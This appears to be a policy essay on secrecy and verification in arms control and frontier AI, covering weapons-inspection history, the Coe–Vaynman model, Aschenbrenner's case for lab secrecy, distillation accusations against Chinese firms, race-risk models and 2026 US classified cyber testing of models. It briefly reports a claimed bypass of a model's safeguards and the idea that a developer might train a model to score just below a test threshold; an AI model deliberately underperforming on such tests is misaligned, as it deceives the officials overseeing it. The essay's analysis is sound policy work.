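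On November 19 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks. The regular data exchanges and the right to inspect ended with New START, but the obligation to give notice of launches did not, because it comes from a separate 1988 agreement.

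### Biological returns that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Since 1987 its members have relied on the yearly declarations that Puscas found scant and inconsistent. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that fewer than half the members filed declarations in any year until 2021, and also complained of restricted access and a lack of analysis.

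More governments now file returns with the convention's support unit, which received a record 113 in 2024, from about 60 percent of members, according to an automatic transcript of its chief's remarks at a meeting in Geneva (United Nations, 2025). The number of states that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Of the governments that had filed in 2025 by that August, about 65 percent restricted their returns to other members. At a workshop for the people responsible for the returns, only 7 percent of about 60 respondents said they regularly looked at those of other countries.

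The Soviet Union joined the annual exchange in 1987 but left its offensive biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, out of its returns. The returns were unchecked, and they could not have exposed the programme because the officials who concealed it also controlled the information on the forms. Western governments learned the extent of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia filed a return admitting to past offensive work, but the United States and Britain considered the account incomplete.

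Members could have responded by setting up inspections. A history of the Soviet programme, cited in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, concludes that the United States passed up the chance in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. Ten years later the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would endanger national security and companies' confidential information. Governments considering inspections of AI companies would hear the same two objections. Members were still divided in August 2025, when CBW Events reported that some saw voluntary transparency as a distraction from formal verification, while others saw it as a way to test ideas for verification.

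### Sharing weapon-safety methods

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since a bomb launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. He did not disclose the locks' design or how engineers built them into a warhead. Soviet engineers could work that out once they knew the idea was practical. Soviet weapons later had locks of their own, although it is hard to establish how much the American disclosures contributed.

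Sharing is harder when the recipient needs detailed help. In the 1990s the United States gave Russia armoured blankets and improved railcars to protect warheads in transit, which Russian crews could use without explaining how their weapons worked. After 2001 American officials helped Pakistan guard its arsenal, but the *New York Times* reported in 2007 that they had withheld coded locks, partly because they feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their bombs. If a government were offered a rival's AI safety software, it would have similar reasons to worry about a back door. It could more easily accept a published method that its own engineers could rebuild.

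### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could save money by agreeing to the balance of power they would have reached anyway. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating alone does not explain the rarity, since a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look everywhere. A workable deal must be transparent enough to deter cheating while leaving the inspected state secure.

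In the basic model an observer watches a builder that could secretly acquire new weapons. The results are similar when both sides can build. In simplified notation:

- V = 1/(1 − δ) is the total value of lasting peace without arming, where each period of peace is worth 1 and δ is the weight that each state puts on the next period compared with this one.
- k is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that it succeeds within one period.
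- τ is the chance that the observer detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- W is what the builder can expect from conflict once it has the new weapons, and n is what it gets if there is no deal.
- a and b are what the observer and the builder each get if the observer punishes cheating, using anything useful that monitoring has revealed.

The transparency requirement is:

δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ](V − a − b) ≥ δλ(W − b) − k

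The left side is the builder's expected loss from ending the deal, because the observer learns of an attempt if it succeeds or if monitoring catches it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Better monitoring raises τ, which increases the expected loss.

The security requirement is:

a + r ≤ V, where r = λW + (1 − λ)n − k/δ

Here r is what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal must give the observer at least a and the builder at least r, or one of them will abandon it. If inspections reveal valuable military secrets, a rises until a + r is more than there is to share.

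As an invented example, suppose δ = 0.9, so V = 10. An attempt to arm reduces the builder's payoff by 0.1 and has a 0.1 chance of success in each period. The builder would get 7 from conflict once it had the new weapons. Without a deal, an arms race leaves the observer with 6.5 and the builder with 3, and wastes the remaining 0.5. Then r is about 3.29. The table compares three kinds of monitoring.

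| Invented example | τ | a | b | Expected loss from cheating | Temptation to cheat | a + r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.17 | 0.26 | Does not apply | No deal: the builder would cheat |
| Limited inspections | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 9.89 | Deal possible |
| Inspections anywhere | 0.9 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 10.29 | No deal: inspections reveal too much |

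With limited inspections, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) × 0.5, or about 0.29, and the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (7 − 2.9) − 0.1, or about 0.27, so the deal just passes. Allowing inspections anywhere would deter cheating more, but the observer could gain so much by exploiting what it learned that no division of the 10 would satisfy both sides.

One surprising result is that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, some arms-control deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is why negotiators are interested in devices that can confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design.

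Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit the theory reasonably well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft, because commercial factories could switch to military production. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because the sites they most wanted to see included his palaces and his bodyguards' offices. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

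### Cases the model handles badly

The Biological Weapons Convention does not fit the theory neatly. States signed a ban that neither satellites nor inspectors could enforce, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. The model explains the cheating better than it explains why states signed, since an agreement qualifies as a deal in the model only if the parties refrain from arming. Governments may sign a weak treaty for other reasons, such as reputation, or because they have already given up the weapon, as the United States had before it joined the convention.

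The model only partly explains the end of New START. It fits Putin's complaint in 2023 about opening bases that Ukraine was attacking, because inspections had become more dangerous to Russia. But Moscow's later offer to keep the limits failed because Washington wanted China to join, not because of that danger. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits, with more than 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. The model includes only two states, so it cannot show how a third can prevent a deal between them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more broadly that rivals must be willing to bargain before the design of inspections matters.

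The model also depends on states punishing the cheating they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a builder expects no punishment, even perfect monitoring will not deter it.

Maurer (2018) shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments seek military advantage from agreements, as well as stability and disarmament. Coe and Vaynman reasonably answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. But their theory is better at identifying which forms of monitoring would make a deal fail than at predicting when two governments will want one.

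### What missiles have that AI lacks

A missile is large and has few civilian uses. It takes time to build, it needs a launcher, and its flight is visible from far away. An inspector can count the warheads on it without learning how they work. By contrast, satellites can't detect an employee copying AI model weights to another site or a developer improving a model with a better training method. The same model might also both write software for a bank and search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

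Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian. They cite cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships, but do not apply their theory to AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that agreement is most difficult when observers cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and when both the armed forces and the wider economy rely on the technology. Frontier AI meets both conditions. The first requires inspectors to look more closely, and the second means they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

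Secrecy also causes more trouble in AI because a model's capability is hard to separate from the method behind it. A missile count reveals almost nothing about warhead design, but an inspector checking that a developer had not trained a forbidden model might ask for training records or the model's weights. Civilian ownership could help, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of private firms to expose fewer military secrets than inspections of bases. This advantage shrinks once AI companies work for defence ministries and use the same data centres for military and commercial customers. Data centres are the closest equivalent to missile silos. An observer could count their chips to estimate how large a model the other side was able to train, but would learn little about what it had trained.

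## A race plan built on secrecy: Situational Awareness

Arms-control inspections require some openness from the side being inspected, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants American AI companies to be more secretive. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he argues that the United States leads the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. He expects Chinese spies to wipe out that lead unless the companies protect their research far better. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, but it focused on funding and contracts, so Aschenbrenner makes the fuller case for secrecy.

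### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that companies might build AGI within three or four years. Such systems could then do AI research themselves and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He calls this an intelligence explosion and believes that a lead of even a few months in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. If he is right, AI research deserves at least as much protection as the designs of bombers and submarines.

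Aschenbrenner wants to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets. Weights are the obvious target because a thief who copies one file gets the product of years of work. But he concedes that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model family, would not have helped China much. He worries most about a later theft, in which China takes a model that can automate AI research and uses it to start its own intelligence explosion. The United States and China would then both skip safety precautions to stay ahead.

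Aschenbrenner argues that algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier because developers were already working out the methods for AGI in 2024. He estimates the value of these secrets from past progress, in which better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. At that rate, keeping two years of progress secret would give a developer the equivalent of ten times its rival's computing power, and keeping four years secret would give it the equivalent of a hundred times. He expects American secrets to provide an advantage equivalent to between 10 and 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he guesses that American export controls on chips raise Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold.

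He also expected developers to run short of text for training, and then extra computing power would stop producing better models. Companies were trying to get past this "data wall" with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and with training data that models generate themselves. A country without the new methods would be unable to keep improving its models, however many chips it had.

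The plan requires little censorship of journals because, as Aschenbrenner observes, the leading companies had already stopped publishing their advances. He concentrates instead on leaks through employees and computers. He writes that thousands of people have access to important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that researchers discuss their work at San Francisco parties. He quotes an indictment alleging that a Google engineer copied company code into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

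He wants the companies to begin with the precautions of secretive hedge funds, which they could adopt on their own. As Chinese spying grew more intense, the government would help them move to much stricter ones:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like military bases, including those that serve customers
- research offices inside SCIFs, the sealed facilities where officials handle highly classified material
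- security clearances, constant monitoring, integrity tests and less freedom to leave the job
- strict separation of projects, and approval from several people before anyone runs code
- regular test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body

Employees who leaked secrets could go to prison. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could impose such penalties across private research.

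Aschenbrenner argues that secrecy would give the United States time for safety work by protecting its lead. With a lead of one or two years, the country could spend an extra six months during the intelligence explosion making sure that its systems behaved as intended, a delay it could not risk if the lead were only one or two months. He adds that a sealed facility would help contain a dangerous model, as well as keep spies out.

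### How far behind the followers are

The available measurements show that the United States leads China by months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

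The gap looks smaller still in Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent (Caixin Global, 2026). This does not contradict Epoch's figure, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close. The estimates in months are also rough, because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a Chinese model with the American model just above it overestimates the lag, while using the one just below underestimates it. Instead, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's results and compare the trends.

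Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and that without better security the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months ended in June 2026. Chinese companies' seven-month lag is consistent with extensive leaks, but they could also have stayed close by inventing their own methods, reading public research or copying the behaviour of American models.

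Reinforcement learning was one of the techniques that Aschenbrenner hoped to deny China, and it shows how quickly a rival can catch up on a method that a company has kept private. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the full training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper describing how it had used reinforcement learning.

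If Chinese methods were seven months behind American ones, then at Aschenbrenner's rate of progress the American lead would be equivalent to having about twice the computing power, far less than the 10 to 100 times he hoped for. His defenders can fairly reply that nobody has tried his plan, so the present lag reflects only ordinary commercial security. Even a twofold advantage is valuable when data centres cost tens of billions of dollars.

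### The distillation accusations

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of copying American models through distillation and using proxy accounts to avoid detection, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

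The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also collected the step-by-step reasoning that models produce before an answer. Moonshot allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

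American companies have made similar accusations. After its first disclosure in February, Anthropic reported further distillation attacks by seven China-based laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The developers presumably have account records to support such claims. The agencies' statement that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy is harder to judge, because their executive summary describes the volume of traffic but does not estimate how much capability it transferred.

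The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. One of the models they list is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1, so it cannot have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Distillation is common, but the ministry's reply does not address the complaint that the accused Chinese companies used disguised accounts and broke the terms of service. Reuters' *US accuses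 Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) noted that the dispute could complicate a meeting planned for later that month between the American and Chinese leaders.

Sealing research offices would do little to prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the answers that a company sells to its customers. To stop it, the company would have to restrict access to the model or make its answers less useful. The agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, but this could also mislead an independent safety tester who sends many unusual questions. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's earlier plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

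Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more optimistic, telling an audience in Dallas that companies which distill American models "can never get ahead of us". A developer that relied entirely on copying would have trouble taking the lead. But Aschenbrenner's plan needs China to stay a year or two behind, and a copier only a few months behind would defeat it.

### Whether companies can keep ideas secret

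Security specialists have written more about protecting weights than about protecting ideas. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, interviewed Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report that sets out five security levels for model weights. Nevo said a Manhattan Project for AI would need the highest level, which is meant to stop the world's best cyber-espionage groups. These groups can have more than 1,000 people, including hackers, recruiters of spies and specialists who tamper with hardware. He also said only small teams would have to work under the strictest rules, because most employees do not need direct access to the weights of the most advanced model.

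Training methods are harder to confine because the researchers who improve them have to understand them. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough, although more need the general idea. A determined spy could still get the details from one of those dozens, and the general idea is valuable too, as the Smyth Report was to Soviet engineers.

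Aschenbrenner's best example of private secrecy is quantitative trading, where an employee could ruin a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet firms like Jane Street, he says, keep their secrets. Two months before he published, Jane Street sued a competitor, Millennium, alleging that two former traders had taken a valuable strategy there. The firms later settled. Jane Street remained very profitable, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that a company can survive some leaks. But trading firms do not normally face a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing their secrets its top priority.

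Giving the public access to models creates another weakness. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that nobody can reliably connect an AI system to the internet and guarantee that attackers cannot extract sensitive information, including its weights. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it questions. A government could avoid this by keeping its best models off the public internet, but the companies would lose the customers who pay for the research.

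### The cost to recruitment and outside review

Strict vetting and mandatory relocation could shrink the workforce. Tschirhart and Stockton report that, by some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Standard government background checks can take months or years, and officials might not be able to complete them for many of these researchers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that engineers ordered to live somewhere remote would join a startup instead.

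Aschenbrenner replies that companies resist security because each fears losing ground to the others. He argues that if every company accepted a 10 percent slowdown, none would fall behind its American competitors, and the country would keep 90 percent of its progress instead of letting China steal all of it. The argument for common rules is sound, but the calculation overstates the case for secrecy. The measured lag suggests that China does not obtain everything at once under present security, and losing a large share of the best researchers could slow the work by much more than 10 percent. Aschenbrenner's stronger reply is that the government will eventually crack down anyway, and that companies will suffer less if they prepare gradually.

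Secrecy would also reduce the number of people able to find safety problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so hinder public debate about the dangers of superintelligence. Independent researchers cannot study a secret training method, even when they can test the released model. If a company used its most capable models only inside a sealed facility, outsiders could not test those models either.

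Cleared reviewers could fill part of the gap, and Aschenbrenner can argue that a few careful reviewers with time are better than many outsiders during a frantic race. But in his essay on security, he does not explain who would ensure that the leader spent its extra months on safety. A lead over China would also give an American company little extra time if an American competitor were a few weeks behind.

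In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the plan's starting assumption, which supporters of racing tend to share, that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that one country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race, so the leader may create some of the pressure it hoped to escape. Aschenbrenner would reply that China will pursue superintelligence anyway once its leaders understand what it can do.

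### A model in which knowledge increases danger

Aschenbrenner's claim that a close race is the most dangerous kind has a mathematical counterpart. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Surprisingly, the teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

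The model uses these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- x is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal probability. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. If the team wins, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- x − s is the team's score, and the highest score wins. Safety therefore costs speed.
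- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own safety level. They compare three states of knowledge:

| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner, up to a maximum of 1 |
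|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own capability | µ / (en) |
| Only their own capability | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second team |

Suppose there are two bitter rivals, with n = 2, e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each starts with an even chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it also makes any victory 0.01 riskier, and because it wins half the time, this cancels the gain. Neither team benefits from reducing safety, so both take full precautions.

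Suppose one team has a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.2, and each knows only its own. The formula gives safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6. The stronger team wins, with a 20 percent risk of disaster. The weaker team takes a bigger risk because it is less confident of being ahead.

If both teams' capabilities become public, the weaker team sees that it is close behind. It gets nothing from its rival's success, so it drops all precautions and reaches a score of 1.2. The stronger team must match that score to stay in front, which leaves it with a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 percent risk of disaster.

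Public knowledge has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart in capability. If their capabilities are 1.8 and 0.5, the weaker team cannot catch up even if it takes no precautions, so the leader can take every precaution and still win.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk with no knowledge | Risk with private knowledge | Risk with public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
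| 1.8 and 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible capabilities | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues state in their summary that danger grows as teams learn more about each other, but their results include exceptions. For example, if e and µ are both 0.5, the formulas give a 78 percent risk with private knowledge and 67 percent with public knowledge. Complete ignorance is also less realistic than it seemed in 2013, when researchers had little idea how hard powerful AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly and know a good deal about their own capabilities.

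### How luck changes the result

The team with the higher score always wins in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made room for luck. They added a number m, which they call decisiveness, to show how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. If d is a state's lead in score over its rival, then:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−md))

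With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 88 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model becomes the earlier one.

Whether public knowledge makes a race safer depends on decisiveness (m). In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners, so they keep more precautions. Under private knowledge, a state that thinks it is weak still gambles. Total ignorance was at least as safe as private knowledge throughout.

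Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases include the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The researchers suggest that credible information about Soviet forces might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite showed Americans they were in a close contest and set off the space race.

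These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match its predictions. In the missile race, American officials also reacted to a deliberately exaggerated Soviet claim that they could not check, so the case supports verified disclosure more clearly than disclosure in general.

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field, where researchers do not know which ideas will work, and high when developers are improving a familiar technology. Frontier AI has probably become more like a familiar technology since 2023, which would strengthen the case for hiding capabilities, but a new training method could make the race unpredictable again. Their model also fixes what each state knows, so states cannot choose to disclose, bluff or spy.

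### Hiding methods while showing capabilities

Both models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities, while Aschenbrenner mainly wants to hide methods. A government could hide its methods and still show its capabilities. If secrecy produced the wide lead he hopes for, the 2013 model implies that the leader would be safest when its rival could see the gap. If the lead remained narrow, showing it could make both sides more reckless. Anyone can already compare released AI systems, so a government could hide only the capabilities of unreleased ones.

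Even a wide, visible lead might not calm a determined enemy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues modelled states choosing whether to use a risky technology before making it safe. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the result, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The players were individuals in a simplified race, so the experiment is only modest evidence about governments.

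The 2013 model leaves out this danger because in it only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the overall risk rose. A leader that used its extra year carefully could still suffer from an accident in a desperate rival's laboratory, so it would have a reason to share some of its safety methods with that rival.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* explores a related bargain, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A country that had kept its methods secret would have something to offer in such a deal, but it would also have to persuade the laggard to trust it. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve.

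## Classified testing of frontier models in the United States, 2026

The US government has not adopted Aschenbrenner's plan, and private companies still decide how to guard their training methods. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The officials did not need a new law to do this.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, and the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), appeared three days later. The order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser,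 the head of CISA and others. The wording leaves some doubt about whether he sets only the threshold or also rules on individual models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the determination as covering individual models too. The tests do not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Under the order, developers can voluntarily ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The government could therefore have access well before the public. Anthropic, for example, had delayed releasing its first Mythos model to the public so that 150 organizations involved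 in cyber defence could use a preview to find and fix software flaws.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying releases. The final order also rules out using these provisions to require a licence for developing or releasing models.

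### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those working at the company, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier, was a version of Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

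Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had received only spoken evidence that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not judge the dispute without seeing the evidence.

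On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored some access to Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in a letter that Fortune (2026) described. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Outsiders cannot learn from either phrase what had been wrong with the model or how Anthropic had fixed it. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute.

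### The August framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for working with developers. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told reporters that the contents were unclassified but that this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

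People briefed at White House meetings described parts of the framework in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers only closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. The government would hold submitted models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Submitting models at that stage keeps early research from the government but leaves less time to act on a bad test result.

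The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Review before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company can withdraw or repair a closed model. The administration's reasons may be partly commercial. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was promoting worldwide adoption of American open models on the day officials told developers about the exclusion.

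The government is therefore hiding how it judges a model more than the model itself:

| Information | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | Classified | Cleared officials |
| The threshold for a covered model | Classified | Cleared officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The August framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Companies that take part |
| A model before release | The company's secret | The company, then the government if the company agrees, then trusted partners |
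| A model after release | Public | Its customers, including outside testers |

Outside testers can study a released model, but they may not be able to repeat the government's tests. Developers often give federal testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST (2026), the government's standards institute, explained in May when its AI testing centre announced new agreements. A public version that refuses to write an attack may look harmless even if the version officials tested was not.

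### Reasons to keep the tests secret

The order gives no reason for classifying the tests, but its supporters could offer several. A realistic hacking test may contain a working attack or an unfixed software flaw, and publishing it would help criminals. Early knowledge of what a model can do is also useful to a government's hackers and defenders. Semafor criticized keeping the whole process secret but called this knowledge "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

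Secret tests are also harder to game. If the questions circulate widely, developers can train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores stop measuring real ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, made this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also train a model to score just below it to avoid the label.

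These are good reasons to hide the questions, but not to hide everything else. Scale's chemistry test, DualChem, shows how much a tester can disclose. Scale developed it with NIST's testing centre and withheld the data from developers, but it announced that the test had 600 questions, named the subjects they covered and reported results for roughly 30 models. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. The NSA could similarly describe the kinds of attack it tests and the broad level of skill that concerns it without publishing any questions.

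### Objections from companies and safety advocates

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". The company also cannot see or contest the test behind the label. Although the label does not oblige a company to do anything under the order, the June suspension strengthens his objection, because the government showed that it could act against a model under other laws and without public evidence. A company that valued its relations with Washington would hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

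Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some smaller laboratories and some that publish their weights fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others noted that exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Developers outside the meetings could not easily tell which effect to expect.

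Critics who disagree about regulation objected to the same secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, expected officials to run an arbitrary licensing system in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". Without published criteria, nobody outside the process can tell whether officials are too strict, too lenient or inconsistent.

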